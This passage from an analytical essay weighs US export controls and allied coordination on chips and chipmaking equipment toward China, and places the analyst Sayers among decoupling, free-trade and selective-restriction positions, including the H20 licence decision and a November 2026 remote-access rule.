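The joint programme again has defensive and offensive halves. Partners would tighten controls on exports and investment, block Chinese telecoms equipment and apps that collect large amounts of data, place narrow limits on visas in sensitive fields, and promote international standards for privacy and data flows. They would also spend more on research and talent, and help workers in older industries. Sayers and Glosserman insist that the defensive measures must be "genuinely multilateral", since companies from other countries will otherwise take the business, and they suggest considering new institutions to coordinate the measures.

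Nearly all of this is preparation. The article does not say whether partners should buy the goods, lend money or retaliate together in the week after China blocks one member's exports. The political scientist Victor Cha later used the same name for a more aggressive strategy, in which countries band together to prevent the coercion. Discussing that version, Drezner observes that most countries China has targeted did not greatly change their alignment and at most offered Beijing symbolic concessions. If so, the danger may be smaller than either version assumes, although the threat of lost trade can still make a government hesitate.

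### Japan, the Netherlands and chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking machines have tested the idea since 2023. The United States could not stop this trade alone, because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes a US official who admitted, after Washington issued its October 2022 rules, that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In 2023 Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands introduced its own for machines it had not previously controlled. China's ambassador in The Hague had warned that Beijing "won't just swallow this".

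So both allies followed Washington only partly. CSIS found that neither had rules like the American ones that cover goods made abroad, and that no ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies under end-user controls like those of the United States. This is partly because allies lack some legal powers, but CSIS concludes that willingness and the capacity to enforce rules also matter, since allies could have controlled more equipment under existing laws.

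Revenue from China helps explain the reluctance. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, ASML earned nearly half its revenue in China in the second quarter of 2024, up from a historical 15 to 20 per cent, and Tokyo Electron earned over 40 per cent of its annual sales there. Chinese buyers had stockpiled machines before the controls took effect, and the two companies kept selling and servicing older models. American firms complained that foreign competitors were taking the sales they had been forced to give up. Sayers and Glosserman had predicted that this would happen if only one country applied controls.

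Washington responded in 2024 by warning that it might use its own rules to block sales of foreign equipment containing even tiny amounts of American technology unless Japan and the Netherlands restricted older machines too. CEPA describes both governments as furious. Unnamed Japanese officials said they would not comply, and the Dutch and Japanese feared that Washington now wanted their companies out of China entirely. US officials then suggested that they would exempt the allies.

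This was coordination under pressure, and it fell short of the partnership Sayers and Glosserman had in mind. In their article, they recognise how much Japan had at stake, noting that China accounted for 24 per cent of Japanese trade and the United States for 15 per cent. But they say only that partners should "properly allocate burdens", without explaining how to share the losses.

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, treats that as the central problem. He argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. He also says that disputes within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China have made Washington's commitment less credible. An ally has little reason to give up sales that American companies may be allowed to keep. Sayers and his co-authors propose development finance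 for poorer countries that choose trusted cloud providers, and retraining for workers in declining industries, but nothing for companies such as ASML or Tokyo Electron if they lose their Chinese customers.

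## Where he stands between decoupling and engagement

American writers disagree about how much trade with China the United States should give up, and they hold roughly three positions.

Robert Lighthizer, US trade representative in Trump's first term, favours broad decoupling. He argues that China's trade surpluses of every kind finance its military. By that reasoning, even a surplus in furniture is a security problem, and controls on a few advanced products would leave China with most of the money.

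Free traders such as Stephanie Murphy, a former Democratic congresswoman from Florida, would continue trade with few limits. They argue that export controls cost American companies the profits that pay for innovation. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) opposes a bill to extend controls to more of the chip industry, arguing that Washington is fixated on slowing China and has forgotten what created American leadership.

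The third position is to restrict selected technologies and invest at home. *Key Takeaways from "U.S.-China Technological 'Decoupling'"* (Bateman 2022) recommends narrow restrictions in a few strategic areas and "bold domestic investments" in research and education. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul 2026) also calls for selective decoupling. McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that a sharp or complete break would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

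### How far Sayers holds the third position

Sayers does not compare these three positions and choose one in any of the texts discussed here, so placing him is an inference. It is fairly safe because he calls for both restrictions and investment in his 2020 article with Glosserman, his 2021 essay and his 2023 op-ed with Montgomery.

His comments on outbound investment fit the same pattern. On 9 August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Two days later Sayers discussed the order at *The Outbound Investment EO* (2023), an online event held by CNAS and the Atlantic Council.

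The order provided for banning some investments and requiring investors to notify the government of others, but it did not create a case-by-case review like the one Washington applies to foreign investment in the United States. It targeted investors who take an active part in young companies. Jin's *Event Summary* reports that Peter Harrell, a former White House official, said at the event that such investors are hard to replace because they bring expertise as well as money. The Treasury Department issued final rules in October 2024 (American Conference Institute, *Post-Election Review of Outbound Investment Policy*, 2025).

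In Jin's paraphrase, Sayers called the order a solid first step. He acknowledged that some people would be disappointed that it left out biotechnology, large batteries and critical minerals. He said Congress could now decide whether to extend it to other sectors, but he did not say, at least in Jin's account, that Congress should add those three. He also praised the administration and Congress for consulting industry since the previous winter.

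Emily Kilcrease, who moderated the event, wrote in CNAS (2023) that China hawks had wanted the order to decouple investment more fully, while industry would resent new obstacles. Economists would object that China could raise capital elsewhere. Sayers welcomed a narrow order that Congress might widen, which kept him at some distance from both the hawks and the companies.

Sayers has said more against engagement than against decoupling, and in 2021 he called the end of engagement overdue. His main argument against decoupling, which he made with Glosserman, is that no country can make everything it needs. He does not answer Lighthizer's claim about surpluses or Murphy's claim about lost profits in any of these texts.

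Sayers also seems readier to restrict trade than Bateman, although both combine restrictions with investment. Bateman stresses that restrictions should be narrow. Sayers has proposed action on telecoms equipment, apps that collect large amounts of data, digital currency and cloud computing, and has said much less about what Washington should leave alone.

### Trade as a whole or a few technologies

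Lighthizer is right that the Chinese government can tax income from any export and spend it on missiles. But it can also tax what companies sell at home, and exporters who lose American customers can look for others. Cutting American purchases by a dollar would therefore reduce the PLA's budget by much less than a dollar. Withholding a chip that China cannot make or buy elsewhere affects its capabilities more directly and disrupts less trade.

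Deciding which technologies belong on the list is harder. Hannah Kelley, another contributor to the CNAS commentary, observed that investment in harmless technology can build know-how that a government later uses for harmful purposes. Her colleague Tim Fist described a gap in the AI ban that the Treasury Department was considering. The ban covered only systems designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, so it would have omitted the most capable general-purpose models, which are mostly commercial but could help with cyberattacks or weapons design.

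Sayers's focus on military-civil fusion gives Washington only a loose test for which technology ties with China to restrict, because that strategy draws on many kinds of commercial technology.

Rare earth metals are essential to many electronic goods, and China's dominance in them has little to do with advanced chips. Yet according to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing's export controls on these metals frightened the Trump administration into a technology détente. A list of sensitive technologies would have missed this danger. Broad decoupling would eventually remove it, but so would finding other suppliers, which would be much cheaper. Sayers's work on economic coercion is useful here because it directs attention to what China can withhold, which matters more in this case than the size of its surplus.

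### Whether controls slow China more than they speed its self-reliance

Export controls on American chips give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If those sales pay for better Chinese chips, Washington may delay China by a few years and then face a stronger competitor.

Defenders of controls reply that Beijing had already chosen self-reliance. FDD (2025) points out that China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans from 2015, whereas American semiconductor controls only began to take shape after 2019. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reaches the same conclusion about chipmaking equipment. So controls did not start the drive, but they could still have accelerated it, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* judges that Biden's controls "turbocharged" it. The Cipher Brief's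 *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic production. Ren, who had every reason to sound confident in front of Xi, also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed at over 70 per cent self-sufficiency.

The controls have also caused real delays. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* opposes the policy but accepts that controls set back China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. It also describes how SMIC, China's state-backed foundry, has pushed foreign machines beyond their rated specifications to make chips the controls were meant to block.

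Some of the cost of controls falls on American companies. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that controls had limited China's access to essential equipment, but that American firms were losing market share in China and, with it, revenue for developing new technology. This supports Murphy's argument, although it does not show that the lost revenue outweighs the delay. In September 2026 Wessner, also writing for CSIS, argued for combining targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation, which is close to what Sayers had asked for in 2021.

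Three more recent measures bear on the question, and all have serious limits.

**Computing power.** In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use. In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese customers rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how well China expands its own production:

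| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow Chinese growth. By these estimates, controls would have to backfire badly to cancel out their benefit by 2030. But the estimates depend on assumptions about factories that China has not yet built, and they stop at 2030, when a strong chip industry would leave China better placed for the following decade. They also measure the quantity of computing power, which is only one ingredient of AI or military strength.

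Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, describes a report that identified hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies sought advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China, says that smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the bureau that enforces the rules. The smuggling shows that the controls can be evaded. It also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute, since buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips they could get at home. However, investigators see only some of the smuggling, and buyers who seek chips do not always obtain them.

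Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Fortune (2025) reported expert estimates that the American lead in AI and semiconductors was one to two years at most. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that controls have kept Chinese AI many years behind.

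However, a comparison of publicly available models leaves out those that American companies have built but not released. It also does not show how many users a Chinese company can serve, which depends on its supply of chips. A small gap is poor evidence of self-reliance, because until recently Chinese developers could rent American chips in foreign data centres. And nobody knows how large the gap would be if Washington had never imposed controls.

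Rhodium Group describes a dispute about AI that helps build its own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the first country to fully automate this work could gain a decisive lead, perhaps within months. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his allies expect a more ordinary course of development and think tighter controls would mostly hasten China's independence from American chips. A delay of one or two years would matter a great deal if the first group is right, but may not justify hastening that independence if the second is.

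The evidence so far supports the claim that controls slow China in the short run better than the claim that they have backfired. It is not yet enough to tell what will happen after 2030. Sayers does not weigh these effects in the texts discussed here, and his case for restrictions would be stronger if he did.

### The H20 decision

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The Trump administration barred its sale to China in April 2025, then signalled in July that it would grant licences. In August the administration arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. An analyst quoted by Fortune linked the July decision to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing.

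A supporter of broad decoupling would probably have kept the ban. Lighthizer's argument about surpluses does not require a ban, because selling chips to China reduces its surplus with the United States, so the reason would have to be the technology itself. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Liz Tobin, a former White House official, made that argument in an article reported by The Washington Times (2025). They warned that the sale might be remembered as the moment when the United States gave up its technological advantage.

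Free traders would allow the sale because Nvidia would earn money for research and Chinese developers would keep using American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that leaving the whole market to Huawei would amount to a huge subsidy for its research, as quoted in Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?*. A consistent free trader would still object to the 15 per cent charge, because it takes some of the profit that is supposed to pay for innovation.

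People who favour selective restriction could support or oppose the licence, depending on how much the chip would help China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) considered it unlikely to transform Chinese AI and was more concerned that Washington was trading security licences for revenue. But 20 security experts and former officials called the H20 "a potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI, according to *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales*. They emphasised inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A chip that lags behind the best for training can still be very useful for inference. For that reason, the case for refusing the licence looks stronger, and the revenue share does nothing to reduce the risk.

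Sayers does not appear to have commented publicly on the H20, but some of his colleagues have commented on US chip policy. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025) reports a warning from Divyansh Kaushik, a colleague at Beacon, that the approval could make it harder to persuade allies to restrict their own sales. Scissors and Wong (2026), two of Sayers's colleagues at AEI, accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. Neither statement is evidence of what Sayers thinks, and his own principles could support either allowing or restricting H20 sales. He wanted to keep American technology from the PLA, but he also insisted that defensive measures be multilateral, and he has not said how to treat chips weaker than the best.

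### Later sales and the rule of November 2026

Washington later also licensed exports of the H200 to China. By late 2026, the argument that sales would keep China dependent had lost some support. Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by that argument after Chinese companies obtained and copied leading technology, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

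Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting advanced chips they could not import and using them over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. Its announcement, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the measure, which is unusual for an export rule.

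The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying customers with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but exporters must report the transactions.
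- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that chips they handle for unapproved designers fall outside the controls.

On 23 November the Commerce Department also added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that officials had stalled the listing for months.

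The rule is a selective restriction, but it is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences. A Chinese company may be able to buy a chip with the US government's permission while losing access to the same chip in a rented data centre. Rhodium Group considers this kind of muddled policy the most likely outcome, because US officials fear Chinese retaliation and advisers keep gaining and losing influence in the White House.

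An op-ed by Montgomery and Sayers (2023) addressed a different cloud problem, the spread of Chinese providers abroad. The new rule limits whom other providers may serve, but its exemption could help American cloud companies expand in Southeast Asia, as Montgomery and Sayers wanted, since local competitors will need licences for the same chips. If those licences are slow to arrive, some competitors may buy from Huawei instead.
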